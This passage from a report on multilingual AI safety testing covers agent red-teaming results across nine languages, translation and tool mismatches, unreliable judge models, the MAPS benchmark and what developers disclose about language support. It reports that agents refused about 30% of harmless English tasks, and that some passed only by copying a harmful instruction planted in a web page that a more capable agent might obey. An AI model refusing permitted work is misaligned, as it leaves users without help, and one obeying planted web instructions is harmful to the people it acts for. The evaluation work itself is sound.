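Across the two models, agents passed about 40% of the English tasks, compared with an average of about 35% for all nine languages. Only the larger model showed this advantage, and the differences between languages were not consistent across types of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

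Failing a task also didn't always mean that an agent had behaved unsafely. Agents failed if they refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if they couldn't use the tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Agents also sometimes passed only because they treated a harmful instruction in a web page as ordinary text to copy. A more capable agent might understand the instruction and follow it.

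Translating a task for an agent is harder than translating a question. If the request spells a colleague's name in Hindi script but the simulated address book has it in Latin letters, the agent may not find her. Seah and colleagues report that mismatches between tasks and tools sometimes made the tools fail. One of the two models also had trouble staying in the language of the task. When the task was in Telugu, its output was in Telugu only about half the time.

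Automated scoring was less reliable than in the chat exercise. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other, which officially supports only English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans, so relying on them would have made Mandarin look less safe than it was.

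MAPS, a benchmark from 2025, compares agents across languages on a larger scale. It translates four existing English test sets, covering general assistance, programming, mathematics and security, into at least ten other languages. Agents tended to be less capable and less secure outside English, and the drop was larger when more of the task was translated. A real weakness in the models could explain this, but so could translation errors, since longer translations contain more of them. The results don't show how much of the drop is due to each.

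### What developers disclose about languages

Red-teaming by outsiders matters more because few developers publish their own results for each language, as Yong and colleagues found. Even basic claims about language support are hard to compare. When IMDA chose models for its 2024 exercise, Llama would state that it didn't support Korean, while Cohere advertised Aya as a multilingual model. Anthropic made no claims about Claude's proficiency in particular languages, but didn't clearly list its limits. In the agent exercise, the developer of the larger model described it as multilingual without naming any languages.

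ADL quotes a more recent statement from Anthropic that Claude's performance varies by language and is particularly strong in widely spoken ones. This warning is useful, but it is about general performance. The company with Thai customers would still not know how often Claude gives unsafe answers in Thai, whether it recognizes Thai insults, or whether anyone has tested it as an agent in Thai.
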